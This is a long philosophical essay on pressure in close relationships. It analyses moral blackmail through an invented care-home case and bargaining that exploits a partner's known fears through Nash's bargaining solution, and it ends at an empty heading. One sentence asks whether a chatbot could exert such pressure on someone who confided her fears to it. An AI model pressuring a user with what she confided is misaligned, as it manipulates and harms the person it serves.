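# Pressure in close relationships without threats or lies: moral blackmail and undercut bargaining

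## What is pressure that neither threatens nor deceives?

Interpersonal pressure is an attempt to get someone to do something by making it harder for her to refuse. Threats and lies are the best-known ways to do this, and their faults are easy to name. A threat takes away choices, and a lie distorts the information people use to choose. But much of the pressure that relatives, partners and close friends put on each other involves neither, and still leaves the person feeling that she could not have said no.

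Pressure that neither threatens nor deceives takes at least two forms. One is moral blackmail, which *Moral Blackmail and the Family* (Keller, 2016) describes as manipulating a person's circumstances so that it would be morally wrong for her to do anything except what the blackmailer wants. The other is undercut bargaining, in which one person uses what they know of the other's weak points to wear down the other's ability to hold out. In both forms, the pressing party is the person who applies the pressure, and the target is the person who feels it.

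### Five neighbouring ideas

Coercion, on a common definition, is getting someone to act by threatening to leave her worse off than she ought to be if she refuses. For example, a robber says "your money or your life", and the passer-by hands over her purse. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also counts physical force, such as locking someone up. But force leaves its victim nothing to decide, so threats are what matter for pressure. People also use the word more loosely, for peer pressure and the wish to placate one's parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling by stipulation, which leaves a lot of family life outside the concept.

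Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, by a lie or otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe. True statements can also deceive. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. Silence is not a lie on the traditional definition, but it can deceive too. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberately withholding information as deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. The philosopher James Mahon adds that a deceiver must know or truly believe that the belief is false. On both accounts, a person who ends up with only true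 beliefs has not been deceived.

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and letting her judge them, as when a doctor explains why a drug is necessary and the patient, convinced, takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports a variant of this example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote a history and theory of informed consent. In the variant, the doctor makes clear that a refusal will upset her, and the patient, though unconvinced, takes the drug to stay on good terms with her. This is no longer rational persuasion, but it is hardly the kind of coercion a robber uses. Faden, Beauchamp and King called it manipulation, a category whose boundaries philosophers still dispute.

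Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of another's weak position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives an example from John Locke: a seller charges the captain of a distressed ship 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally costs 100. The seller did not cause the storm, he hides nothing, and the captain is presumably better off with the anchor than without it. So exploitation needs neither a threat nor a lie, and it need not leave its victim worse off than before. Locke condemned fitting a price to one man's distress, but he did not object to a merchant who charged more for corn in a port close to famine than in a port with ordinary supplies, so long as the buyers there could afford it. Favours and concessions between intimates have no going rate, and almost every demand can be fitted to the person who has to meet it.

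Vulnerability, finally, is a need, fear, attachment or commitment through which others can hurt or move a person. Someone who cannot bear to be alone, for example, is vulnerable to anyone who might leave her. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, complained that the concept has had too little theory, although concern for vulnerability is central to bioethics. Some vulnerability comes with being human, and some arises only in a particular situation, such as a parent's illness. Making use of a vulnerability is not always wrong, as when a chess player attacks a weak defence.

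### The baseline test

Of these ideas, the threat needs the most care, because whether something counts as a threat often depends on what it is compared with. Most of the modern discussion goes back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, one person coerces another when he wants to keep her from doing something and credibly tells her that, if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive, and she holds back at least partly to make that consequence less likely. The consequence must be one the speaker says he will bring about himself, so merely warning someone of bad weather is not coercion.

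An ordinary offer, like a threat, attaches a consequence to a choice, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A travel agent, for example, will supply a holiday if and only if the customer pays. Even the words "your money or your life" could describe a drug company's offer to sell a cure.

Theorists distinguish threats from offers by using a baseline, which is how the target would stand without the proposal. They take whichever of the proposal's two outcomes the target likes less and compare it with the baseline. The passer-by who keeps her purse will suffer harm, and people who keep their purses normally suffer none, so the robber is making a threat. The customer who keeps his money gets no holiday, which leaves him where he already stood, so the travel agent is only making an offer.

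Nozick saw that "normally" is ambiguous, and illustrated this with a slave owner who beats his slave every day. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain thing. Compared with what usually happens, which Kiener calls the statistical baseline, this is an offer, since refusal brings only the usual beating. But it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, the moral baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave plainly prefers the moral one, on which he faces no beating. Critics objected to letting the recipient's wishes decide. Michael Gorr instead wanted them to decide in every case. But customers would like free electricity, so on Gorr's rule a power company that proposes to cut off those who do not pay would be coercing them.

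Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which became the standard work, relies on the moral baseline and sets two requirements for coercion. The pressing party must indicate that refusal will leave the target worse off than she ought to be, which often means proposing to violate her rights. She must also have no reasonable choice but to give in, so a trivial threat does not coerce, however wrongful it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

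A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than she would otherwise be or, on a second reading, worse off than she should be. A robber's demand is a threat on both readings. Within a family, a proposal can easily be a threat on one reading but not the other, because what relatives usually do for each other differs from what they owe each other.

### Why closeness matters

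Strangers can threaten and lie too, but they mostly lack the personal knowledge that quieter kinds of pressure require. A woman tells her partner, and perhaps nobody else, what she fears most. A brother knows without asking what his sister could never bring herself to do. The psychotherapist Susan Forward helped to popularise the term "emotional blackmail". *Emotional Blackmail* (2012), a Daily Omnivore blog post, summarises her view that the people who practise it are often friends, colleagues and relatives, and that they may know the target's vulnerabilities and deepest secrets. Forward was describing people who threaten, openly or not, to punish, but the same knowledge is just as useful to someone who makes no threats.

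Refusal also has worse consequences in a close relationship. A customer who turns down a salesman loses the product and perhaps gets a sour look, while a daughter who turns down her family may face years of coolness at every gathering. If she believes she owes her relatives something, she also has her own conscience to deal with. Sulking works as a sanction only on someone who cares about the person sulking or has to live with them.

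Close relationships are also hard to leave. Writing about markets, the philosopher Joan McGregor argued that superior bargaining power can itself be coercive, whatever the baseline. Her conditions include that the weaker party depends on the stronger, for instance because she has nobody else to deal with, and that the stronger party can influence whether she suffers a serious evil, such as losing her health or security. Buyers in a market can usually find another seller, but a brother can't be replaced and a long-term partner is hard to replace. John Stuart Mill made a related point about marriage in 1848. Where the law gave a husband everything his wife acquired and compelled her to live with him, Mill saw some ground for regarding everything she did as done under coercion. The law has since changed in many countries, but shared homes, children and money still make leaving difficult.

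### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are inventions, with the details chosen to keep threats and lies out.

**The care case.** An elderly man is in hospital and cannot go back to living alone. His son has been handling the arrangements, which include a place in a care home and an agency that could send carers. The son tells the hospital that his sister will take their father in. He then lets the care-home place go and the agency's booking expire. Two days before the discharge, he rings his sister, who has formed no view about the plans, and tells her truthfully that nobody else will take their father. She clears out her spare room for him.

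**The move case.** A couple are deciding whether to move to his city, as he wants, or stay in hers. She has told him in confidence that she dreads living alone. During the discussion he says, calmly and truthfully, that he would manage well without her. He has no settled plan to leave and does not claim to have one. She thinks about it overnight and agrees to move.

Neither case contains a lie. The brother gave the hospital a forecast that he believed, and it came true. He may have misled the staff if they took him to mean that his sister had already agreed, but they did not have to take the father in. Everything he told his sister was true. His earlier silence, while the other arrangements lapsed, would have deceived her if she had taken it as a sign that all was well, but in the case as told she had not. The pressure does not depend on the silence. If he had announced in advance that he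 was giving up the care-home place, she would have been in much the same position, provided that she could not find another place in time.

The man in the move case did not deceive her, because he meant her to believe that he could cope without her, and that was true. He would have deceived her if he had been bluffing, or if he had wanted her to believe that he was about to go when he was not.

It is harder to decide whether the two men made threats. The brother attached no consequence to a refusal. He reported a situation, and their father would be the first to suffer if his sister said no. Refusing leaves her no worse off than she was when he telephoned, but worse off than a week earlier, when their father still had somewhere to go, and that earlier comparison makes the call look more like a threat. David Zimmerman's work on coercive offers gives a reason for using the earlier comparison.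 He imagined an employer who has been preventing anyone on an island from building boats and who offers a destitute person there work for very low pay. Zimmerman argued that we should compare the offer with how the person would stand if the employer had not interfered, and that by this measure the offer coerces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the coercion, if there is any, lies in stopping the boats and not in offering the job.

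The moral baseline also counts against the brother. Hunt (2020) holds that adult siblings owe it to each other to cooperate in looking after their parents and to make decisions about care together. The sister lost her share in that decision before she had a chance to refuse anything, and agreeing would not have restored it. Whether a robber harms his victim depends on the victim's answer, whereas the brother had already done the harm when he called. If this is a threat, it is an unusual one. The closest thing in the literature is a scholarly dispute, mentioned by Kiener, over whether a person who sees no morally acceptable alternative to giving a kidney to a spouse is under coercive pressure.

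In the move case, the man states no condition, but his partner might still infer that he will leave if she won't move. On the statistical baseline this is a threat, since she could expect the relationship to continue. On the moral baseline it probably isn't, because people may leave their partners and she has no right that he stay. Under Nozick's rule, the baseline is whichever one she prefers, which makes it a threat again. So even if we read a condition into his words, whether they amount to a threat depends on which theory we use.

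Some theories of coercion do cover threats to do something one has every right to do. Stephen White argued in 2017 that emotional blackmail often works this way. On his account, the threatener makes a permissible act depend on the target's answer, which gives her a responsibility for preventing it that she should not have to carry. This fits a man who says "move, or I go", but it is much less clear that it fits one who only says how he would cope.

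Both men may simply have been persuading. Each gave a woman true and relevant information, and she acted on it. But the brother had created the fact he reported, and the other man chose his from all the true things he might have said, knowing how it would affect someone afraid of living alone. Is either of these manipulation? Does it matter morally that one man changed the facts while the other only mentioned one? And when the sister and the partner said yes, did they consent in a way that should hold them to it? Another question is who can exert this kind of pressure. Kiener notes that almost all theorists assume coercion requires a person or a group and that circumstances alone cannot coerce. It is a separate question whether quieter pressure also requires a person, or whether a chatbot could exert it on someone who has confided her fears to it.

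## What is moral blackmail, and how does it bind its target?

The brother in the care case let two other arrangements lapse, which left his sister with no decent way to refuse. This looks like what Keller calls moral blackmail. Keller defines it as wrongful, so a justified use of the same method would not count.

The blackmailer has to intend the result. If the brother had forgotten to renew the agency's booking, his sister would be in the same difficulty, but only through his carelessness. The care case is moral blackmail only if he let the arrangements go in order to leave her no choice, and we will assume from here on that he did. He can put pressure on her by changing her situation without needing to change her beliefs, so she may know exactly what he is doing and still be unable to refuse with a clear conscience. Refusing must also actually be wrong. It is not enough that she thinks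 she must take her father in, or that her aunts will say so.

### Ordinary blackmail and emotional blackmail

The legal theorist Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, used "moral blackmail" to mean a morally wrongful threat to do something morally permissible, whereas Keller's blackmailer need not make any threat. Berman imagined an acquaintance who discovers that a married man is having an affair. The acquaintance may lawfully tell the man's wife, and many people would think it morally acceptable to do so. But if he demands $10,000 to keep quiet, he commits a crime, and most people would say he also acts wrongly. This is puzzling because people may usually threaten to do whatever they may do. A shopkeeper, for example, may keep his goods, so he may also say that he will keep them unless the customer pays.

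The unfaithful husband can refuse to pay. He may lose his marriage, but refusing isn't wrong, and paying is arguably worse because it buys him more time to deceive his wife. The sister has no such way out, because if she refuses, an old man has nowhere to sleep. A man who sells his silence must also state his terms, whereas the brother could have said nothing and let the hospital ring his sister, and she would have been just as stuck.

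Emotional blackmail, in Susan Forward's sense, works through fear, obligation and guilt, and the obligation need not be real. Forward and her co-author Donna Frazier sorted emotional blackmailers by whether they threaten to punish the target, to harm themselves, to suffer, or to hold back a reward. A host might sigh that he had been saving this food for himself and wonder what will become of him now. A guest who leaves it on the plate has done nothing wrong, but she may feel that she has. Assertiveness trainers teach people in her position to repeat a neutral sentence, such as "No thank you, I'm not hungry", until the pressure stops.

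That advice works against emotional blackmail because the target feels guilty without having a real obligation. It would not help the sister, because her father would still need a bed however often she repeated a neutral sentence. A target of emotional blackmail can often escape by thinking clearly about what she owes, but a target of moral blackmail who does this finds that she really does owe it. The obligation can also exist without guilt. A callous sister might feel none, and the brother's plan would then fail, but it would still be wrong of her to leave her father stranded.

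In real families people do both at once, and the target may find it hard to tell a duty from a bad feeling. Someone who mistakes guilt for duty will give in when she doesn't have to. People also mistake a duty for mere guilt, as when a son who never visits his mother tells himself that she is manipulating him. The anthropologist Daniel Miller has complained that popular psychology turned "emotional blackmail" into a defence against showing any consideration for others.

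### How an option becomes a duty

Suppose a woman has a duty to see that a certain need is met, and she can do this in any of three ways, A, B or C. She must do at least one, but she may choose which. Someone then makes B and C impossible, while the need remains. A is no better than before, and it may be the option she liked least, but it is now compulsory because someone removed the alternatives.

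This works only if she has the duty to begin with or acquires it along the way. The other ways of meeting it must really be gone, at least while the need is urgent. And A must not burden her so much that she would be justified in refusing even as the last resort. These conditions limit what the blackmailer can demand. He has no reason to force her into something she would have done gladly, and if he asks for too much, she can justifiably refuse. Had the sister been in the middle of chemotherapy, for example, she could have said no and left her brother to deal with the problem.

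Before her brother did anything, the sister probably had a loose duty to help see that their father was looked after, and several ways of meeting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* lists five theories of what adult children owe their parents. On the debt theory, a child should repay what her parents spent on her. On the friendship theory, her duties come from the relationship they have now, so a daughter who has drifted away from her father may owe him little. A third theory bases the duty on gratitude, and a fourth on special goods, which are things a parent can get from hardly anyone but a child, such as a daughter's company. The fifth combines gratitude with special goods. None of the five obviously requires a daughter to house her father when a decent care home would do.

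The brother gave up the care-home place and then cancelled the agency's carers. He also let time pass, which mattered as much as the cancellations, because his sister could have found another home with a month's notice but probably can't in two days. If the hospital were willing to keep their father for another week, taking him in would no longer be her only acceptable option, and the moral blackmail would be incomplete.

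The brother told his sister, truthfully, that nobody else would take their father, but he was one of the people who wouldn't, and he could have changed his mind during the call. She can point this out, and she would be right, but that won't get their father a bed by the day of his discharge. For practical purposes, she has to treat her brother's refusal as she would treat a snowstorm that had closed the roads, although she can blame him for it.

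Some targets of moral blackmail acquire the duty that binds them only after a relationship has begun. Keller (2018), in *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail*, describes how this can happen to fiduciaries, people whom the law or their profession requires to act for someone else's benefit. By doing her job, a fiduciary can form a special moral relationship with the person she serves, which gives her duties beyond the original ones. Sometimes the beneficiary or an outsider controls how those further duties develop. Suppose that a care worker visits a widow for an hour every morning. Over two years, the widow comes to trust her and will no longer let anyone else wash her. The worker's contract has not changed, but it would now be cruel of her to leave without warning, and anyone who knows this can use it to pressure her.

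### Can it wrong someone to make her do what is right?

The difficulty is that the brother seems not to have wronged his sister. She ought to take her father in, and nobody can complain of having to do what she ought to do. So she has no complaint against her brother, who has only got her to do the right thing. A robber takes money that his victim had every right to keep, but the brother seems to have taken only his sister's chance to say no, and saying no would have been wrong.

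Keller grants that moral blackmail can seem paradoxical, but maintains that it is coherent and already familiar to us. Its familiarity is some evidence for his view, since people in the sister's position commonly feel mistreated. They could be mistaken, though, so the argument still needs an answer.

A fairly simple answer is that the argument considers the sister's choices only from when the telephone rings, by which time refusing is already wrong. A week earlier, she could have taken her father in, agreed to the care home, or worked out a rota with the agency's carers, and any of these would have been permissible. Her brother then took two of those choices away. Refusing became wrong only because he had deprived her of permissible alternatives, so he did more than stop her from doing something wrong.

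Nobody seems to have published a full reply to Keller, but Sophia Moreau's *Objectionable Obligations* (2026) denied a premise of his paradox, that nobody can complain of a genuine duty. On her view, a person can have a real obligation and still have a moral complaint about having it, when the obligation comes from a wrong or an injustice and is still tainted by it.

In a 2024 draft of the same paper, Moreau explained the taint with an example about a falling tree. In one version, the tree comes down in a freak accident and injures a woman's elderly parent. The woman now has the burden of dressing the wounds, tending the garden and feeding the pets, but she has no moral complaint about it. In a second version, the tree belongs to a neighbour who negligently left it standing. Her duties are the same, but now she can resent the neighbour, and he owes an apology to her as well as to her parent.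 In a third version, the neglected tree never falls, but the parent walks out to sketch it, trips on a stone and suffers the same injuries. The neighbour's negligence is still among the causes, since without the tree there would have been no walk, but the daughter has no complaint against him. Leaving the tree was negligent because it might fall on someone, and that isn't how the parent was hurt.

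By this standard, the brother is worse than the neighbour, because he intended to impose extra duties on his sister, while the neighbour only risked imposing them on the daughter. Moreau describes some people in such positions as "caged in", because they are morally compromised whatever they do. If they fail in the duty, they act wrongly, and if they fulfil it, they may help the wrongdoer finish what he started. If the sister clears out her spare room, she does right by her father but also completes her brother's plan.

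In a quarrel between two siblings, we don't seem to need the idea of a tainted duty. The brother removed his sister's options, and she can hold that against him without holding anything against the duty itself. Moreau thinks that redirecting the complaint in this way does not work in every case. Moreau's stronger claim, that the duty itself is tainted, matters more where no single person is to blame, as with the care work that a whole society leaves to women.

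Neither answer fully settles which strategies are wrongful. Suppose a different brother has nursed his father for ten years without his sister's help. He tells her that he will stop in three months, hoping that she will then have no decent choice but to take a turn. He means to bind her by removing an alternative, and it will be wrong of her to refuse when the time comes, yet hardly anyone would say that he wrongs her. Keller can exclude this case because moral blackmail is wrongful by definition, but the definition doesn't tell us which strategies are wrongful. Moreau's account also needs an initial wrong as the source of the taint. If Hunt is right about what siblings owe each other, the brother in the original care case committed such a wrong by deciding alone and not telling his sister until it was too late. Without an earlier breach like this, moral blackmail is much harder to establish.

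### What must she do, and what can she ask for afterwards?

Usually, the target has to do what the blackmailer wants. The political philosopher Daniel Sharp gave an example in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2025) in which Jim starts throwing babies into a pool and Tina is the only capable swimmer around. Tina has a complaint against Jim for making her into a rescuer, but she still has to get the babies out. It would be absurd for her to let them drown on the grounds that Jim shouldn't have thrown them in. Moreau takes the same view of parents who cannot afford any help with a severely disabled child who needs care around the clock. The state should do more for them than it does, but they still can't leave the child alone to go to the cinema.

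The sister's duty, however, is to her father, and it extends only as far as his needs. Her brother may want much more than that, since he would like to be rid of the responsibility for good. Their father needs a bed, meals and someone in the house from the day of the discharge until there is a proper arrangement. She can take him in for three weeks, put his name down at the care home again that same afternoon, and tell her brother she has done so. She can also ring the hospital and explain that nobody consulted her. Conscientious people are prone to the mistake of giving in completely when limited help would be enough.

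A rescue can also demand too much of the rescuer. Some philosophers would say very demanding acts of care are admirable but not required. Moreau thinks most attempts to explain these duties away fail, and she is surely right about the ordinary burdens of a few weeks. She would not be right if the sister stood to lose her job and her home.

Once her father is safe, the sister's complaint starts to matter in practice. According to Moreau's drafts, such a complaint can give the person who bore the burden a claim to compensation, make some moral criticism of her inappropriate, and give other people duties to acknowledge what happened and change the circumstances behind it. In the care case, the brother should apologise, repay whatever his sister had to spend, and do the work of finding a new place. If she is short-tempered with everyone for those three weeks, he especially should not reproach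 her for it. None of this depends on her having protested at the time, since a person who sees that she must act at once may well complain only afterwards.

The sister's own conduct could weaken her complaint. Sharp makes a similar point about states, which often help create the conditions that let others pressure them. If the sister had for years left every decision about their father to her brother, she would be badly placed to object that he had made one without her. She could still object that he hid it from her until two days before the discharge.

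### Could she make it a policy to refuse?

People who reliably do their duty are easy to blackmail in this way. If the brother had expected his sister to hang up on him, he would have kept the care-home place. This seems to give her a reason to refuse on principle, much as some governments refuse to pay ransoms, to make the strategy useless. Family members deal with each other for decades, so a sister who gives in this year can expect another call next year.

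Sharp examines this kind of reasoning in international politics. He defines migration blackmail as when one state makes a threat about migration to extract unrelated concessions from another. In 2021, for instance, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus encouraged migrants to travel through his country to Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, probably to press the European Union into lifting sanctions. EU countries suspended asylum procedures, pushed people back across the border and added sanctions. Activists have documented 88 deaths at the Polish-Belarusian border since September 2021.

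Unlike the brother's telephone call, this blackmail involves a threat. But as in the care case, someone other than the blackmailer would suffer from a refusal. If the target state closes its border, it resists the blackmailer but leaves vulnerable people without protection. If it lets them in, it protects them but seems to let the blackmailer impose burdens on it whenever he likes.

Sharp concludes that states may not close their borders in response. The Migration Policy Centre, which hosts a debate on his paper, summarises his reasons: some cases pose no real dilemma, target states have often helped cause the situation, migrants' interests in protection and in avoiding harm outweigh the state's interest in resisting, and the state has other ways to resist. A response published by the Migration Policy Centre (2026) identifies the last reason as the key step in his argument. A state can admit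 people and hear their asylum claims while still refusing the blackmailer's demand, and it can impose sanctions on him. Sharp thinks that opening a safe route may even discourage blackmail, because it signals that the arrival of migrants is no great burden and so gives the blackmailer less to bargain with.

The argument about who is harmed applies to the sister almost unchanged. A policy of refusing would be aimed at her brother but would harm their father, who has done nothing to deserve it. The argument about incentives applies less well. Lukashenko wanted the sanctions lifted, and admitting migrants did not lift them. The brother wanted his sister to take their father in, so she cannot protect their father this way without giving her brother what he wanted. She can withhold only part of it, by keeping her help temporary and by imposing other consequences on her brother.

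The sister might announce a policy of refusal and hope that nobody ever tests it. Berman notes that it may occasionally be permissible to threaten what it would be impermissible to do, with nuclear deterrence as the best-known example. Her announcement might be one of these rare cases, though it would also be a bluff if she always meant to give way. If her brother tested it, she would have to abandon either the policy or their father, and he probably knows her well enough to guess which.

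Refusing outright is therefore hard to defend once the father is about to be stranded, but acting earlier is much easier to justify. The sister can ask the hospital to contact her directly about any change of plan, get her brother's commitments in writing, and say well in advance that she will help with money and visits but will not take their father in. If she says this while the care-home place still exists, nobody suffers, and her brother can no longer claim that he expected her to step in. Sharp likewise recommends that states prevent blackmail by sharing responsibility for refugees fairly before a crisis.

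Two objections to Sharp can also be applied to families. Sandven (2026) thinks the dilemma goes deeper than Sharp allows, because policymakers who do right by migrants risk losing the office that enables them to do it. A daughter who gives up paid work to meet one duty may similarly lose the means to meet others, such as supporting her own children. The other objection, from a response summarised by the Migration Policy Centre, is that Sharp makes too little of migrants' own agency. The same criticism applies to nearly everything said so far about the care case. The father is an adult, and nobody has asked him what he wants. He might prefer a fortnight in an unfamiliar care home to causing a quarrel, and if so, his daughter has an acceptable option that her brother has not removed.

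### Women, governments and the caring professions

Keller thinks that people use moral blackmail to enforce power relationships within families, and especially to uphold the expectation that women and girls will do most of the caring for vulnerable relatives. He calls it an important source of ongoing manipulation and exploitation that too few people recognise.

One episode could lead to the next. Suppose the sister takes her father in for three weeks. She learns which pills he takes and how he likes his tea, and he gets used to her. At the next crisis she is the obvious person to ask, and her reasons for agreeing are stronger than before, because he now depends on her in particular. Moreau describes this pattern across a whole society. Workplaces, laws and upbringing put women in caring roles, other people come to depend on them, and the dependence creates real duties. By fulfilling those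 duties, women may help keep the unfair arrangement going, which gives them a further ground for complaint.

They also face pressure not to complain. In an earlier draft, Moreau observed that many women feel guilty objecting to their share of the work, as if a better person would overlook the unfairness. She suggested that keeping women under such pressure, while everyone else benefits from their silence, may be a distinctive kind of exploitation. So a carer can have a real duty and also feel groundless guilt about resenting it, which is one reason moral and emotional blackmail are hard to separate in practice.

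Not all of this is moral blackmail as Keller defines it, because his definition requires someone who intends to force the target. When four family members vaguely assume that the fifth will manage, none of them may have that intention. Moreau's account requires only an injustice that produces the duty. It therefore covers more of women's care work than Keller's, but it is less useful for deciding whom to blame.

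Intention also matters when judging governments. Keller claims that policymakers use moral blackmail to shift onto families duties of care that the government or society at large would otherwise carry out. A council that closes a day centre, for example, can be fairly sure that sons and daughters, mostly daughters, will not leave their parents sitting alone all day. The closure was negligent if the officials never thought about the families, but much closer to what the brother did if their savings depended on relatives stepping in. Keller's claim is partly factual, and could be checked by looking at what officials wrote when they planned such cuts. The pressure on families can be heavy in either case, since many welfare states have come to rely more on adult children in the same decades that more women have taken paid jobs.

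Keller uses moral blackmail to explain why fiduciaries in the caring professions struggle to keep their personal and professional lives separate, how some of their pay and employment negotiations go, and what is unjust about women doing most of the caring work. Suppose the agency that employs the worker whom the widow trusts cuts the morning visit from an hour to thirty minutes, which is too short to wash and feed anyone. The worker stays for the hour and works half of it unpaid. When she asks for a rise, the agency can offer her very little, because both sides know that she won't leave the widow. An employee in another trade could threaten to quit. She is legally free to do the same, but quitting would hurt someone who depends on her.

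Care workers acting together have a remedy that the sister lacked. When nurses strike but keep emergency cover, they protect their patients and still refuse their employer's terms, much as Sharp thinks a state should admit refugees and still refuse the blackmailer's demands. This remedy requires enough nurses to share the cover, so it isn't available to a worker who is alone every morning with one client.

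## How can knowledge of a partner's weakness be used in bargaining?

The care agency could offer its worker very little because both sides knew that she would not leave the widow. Her duty weakened her position before anyone had named a figure. A fear or an attachment can also weaken someone's position, even when no duty is involved. The woman in the move case has no duty to follow her partner to his city, but she dreads living alone and he knows it, which may be enough to decide where they live.

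"Undercut bargaining" has no established definition, but a working definition is wearing down the other person through her known weak points. Unlike the target of moral blackmail, she may refuse with a clear conscience if she can face what happens afterwards.

A couple is in a bargaining situation when both partners would rather reach an agreement than not, but want different ones. This is true however fond they are of each other, though they may not like to think that they bargain.

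### What each side has without a deal

Suppose a man and a woman can divide 100 points of benefit between them if they agree on how to split them. If they don't agree, each gets only a fallback, which is what that person has without a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems, derived from a few conditions he thought any reasonable solution should meet. One was that two people in identical positions should get identical shares.

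If the man's share is x, his fallback a and her fallback b, Nash's solution is the x that maximizes (x − a)(100 − x − b), which is x = a + (100 − a − b)/2. Each side gets its fallback plus half of what is left of the 100 points. If both fallbacks are 30, 40 points are left over and each side gets 50. If her fallback drops to 10, 60 points are left over, so he gets 60 and she gets 40. He gains 10 points because her fallback is worse, even though the total and his own fallback are unchanged.

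The man can truthfully describe this result in a way that sounds fair. Measured from their fallbacks, they each gain exactly 30 points from the deal, and she gains more than the 20 she would have gained in the even case. But it is debatable whether gains should be measured from the fallbacks, and this is much the same question as which baseline to use in deciding whether a proposal is a threat.

The same arithmetic applies to losses. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) applies Nash's solution to two countries in a trade crisis whose governments both face political pressure at home until the crisis ends. The government under more pressure concedes half the difference in pressure. Similarly, if a week of quarrelling causes the woman 50 points of misery and the man 10, she concedes 20. If she can reduce her misery to 30, perhaps by spending the week with her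 sister, she concedes 10.

The trade model also includes a social norm against giving in to coercion. With this norm, the defending country can tolerate some shortages before they create political pressure, so it concedes less. Friends who tell a woman she is entitled to say no may help her in a similar way, which is one reason it matters whether she has anyone to talk to besides her partner.

These numbers show the direction of the effect, but they should not be taken too literally because they depend on both sides measuring everything in the same units. Nobody knows how many points of liking a city equal one point of dreading an empty flat. A couple also cannot live 60 per cent in one place, although they can trade over other things, such as whose career comes first after the move or when they will reconsider it.

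It is also not obvious what a couple's fallback is. Most couples who fail to agree about something stay together and are cross with each other, so the fallback that matters day to day is an unhappy week at home rather than separation. Sulking makes that week worse. *Sulking into Sex* (Patwardhan, 2024) describes sulking as a withdrawal that keeps the other person's attention. The sulker gives curt answers, sighs or turns away, but stays near enough for the other person to notice. The paper is mainly about people who sulk when their partners refuse sex, but it also gives a domestic example, in which a woman ends her partner's days-long sulk by letting the partner paint her office in the partner's favourite colour.

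Sulking usually makes the sulker miserable too, but it can still get them a better deal. Suppose that both partners' fallbacks start at 30, and that his sulk takes 20 points off hers and 10 off his own. Nash's solution then gives him 55 and her 45. Both would now be worse off without an agreement, but he gains because she minds the silence more than he does. According to Patwardhan, sulking tends to last a long time and spread into the rest of life, because a short sulk would give the other person little reason to submit.

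### Knowing, reminding and lowering

The man in the move case cannot help knowing that his partner dreads living alone, because she told him. He can know this without pressuring her. He might use it to protect her, for example by telling her at the start that he will stay with her whichever city they choose. That would keep her fear from affecting the discussion.

He might also say nothing about her fear and ask for more than he would dare ask of someone less afraid. This takes advantage of her weak position, as Locke's anchor seller did with the ship's captain. It may be no better than undercut bargaining, but it falls just outside the working definition because he does nothing to weaken her further.

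Reminding a partner of her weak fallback can work because people can know something without having it in mind, and they often don't know how their partners would cope alone. The standard theory doesn't account for this. Nash's solution assumes that both sides already know the fallbacks, so mentioning one should change nothing.

When the man says that he would manage well without her, one effect is to give her information about his own fallback. Suppose she had assumed that his was 30 and knew that hers was 10, so she expected him to get 60 and herself 40. If his fallback is really 50, the solution gives him 70 and her 30, and she now has a reason to settle for less. She might well want to know this, even though it weakens her position.

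The remark also reminds her of her own fear, which she already knew about. She had been comparing two cities, and now she is thinking about an empty flat. One way to judge his motive is to ask whether, if he had been the one who could not cope alone, he would have said so in that conversation. If not, he was choosing his facts for their effect on her.

A car dealer also chooses which facts to mention, and few people think much worse of him for it. Dees and Cramton (1991) offer an explanation in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*. They argue that moral obligations rest on trust that other people will keep to the same rules, and that an obligation weakens when people lack grounds for that trust. They use this to explain why so many people are ambivalent about deception over settlement preferences in a negotiation, such as when a buyer conceals how much he would pay.

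Partners have much better grounds for trust than strangers do, so they should get much less latitude. The woman probably would not have told her partner what she feared if she had expected him to bring it up in an argument over where to live. Under Dees and Cramton's theory, once he has used what she confided against her, she has a weaker obligation to be open with him and a good reason to keep her next fear to herself. If he keeps doing this, he will eventually no longer know where she is weak.

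Lowering her fallback goes further than reminding her of it. The man might persuade her to give up the lease on her own flat, or criticise her friends until she stops seeing them. He would then be changing the facts, as the brother did when he let the care-home place go. In the example with 100 points, taking 20 points off her fallback gained the man 10, so a man who thought only of his own share would put up to 10 points' worth of effort into doing it.

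Nash's solution takes the fallbacks as given, however they arose. The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, required the starting point to exclude any advantage that one side had gained by making the other worse off. Under his rule, the couple would restore the 20 points before dividing anything, and the split would again be 50 and 50. This seems right if the man isolated her on purpose. It doesn't help with a fear she had before she met him, because he didn't gain that advantage by making her worse off.

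Sometimes an agreement itself lowers one partner's fallback, without anybody intending it. If the woman moves, she leaves her job and most of her friends behind. Suppose her fallback falls from 10 to 0 while his is still 30. The next time they disagree, about children or money, the solution gives him 65 and her 35. So by agreeing to move, she also accepts a weaker position in later disagreements. She could protect herself by letting her flat for a year instead of selling it, or by keeping some savings in her own name. But these precautions can look like preparations for leaving him, and a partner who wants to pressure her can accuse her of that.

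### Giving up the power to concede

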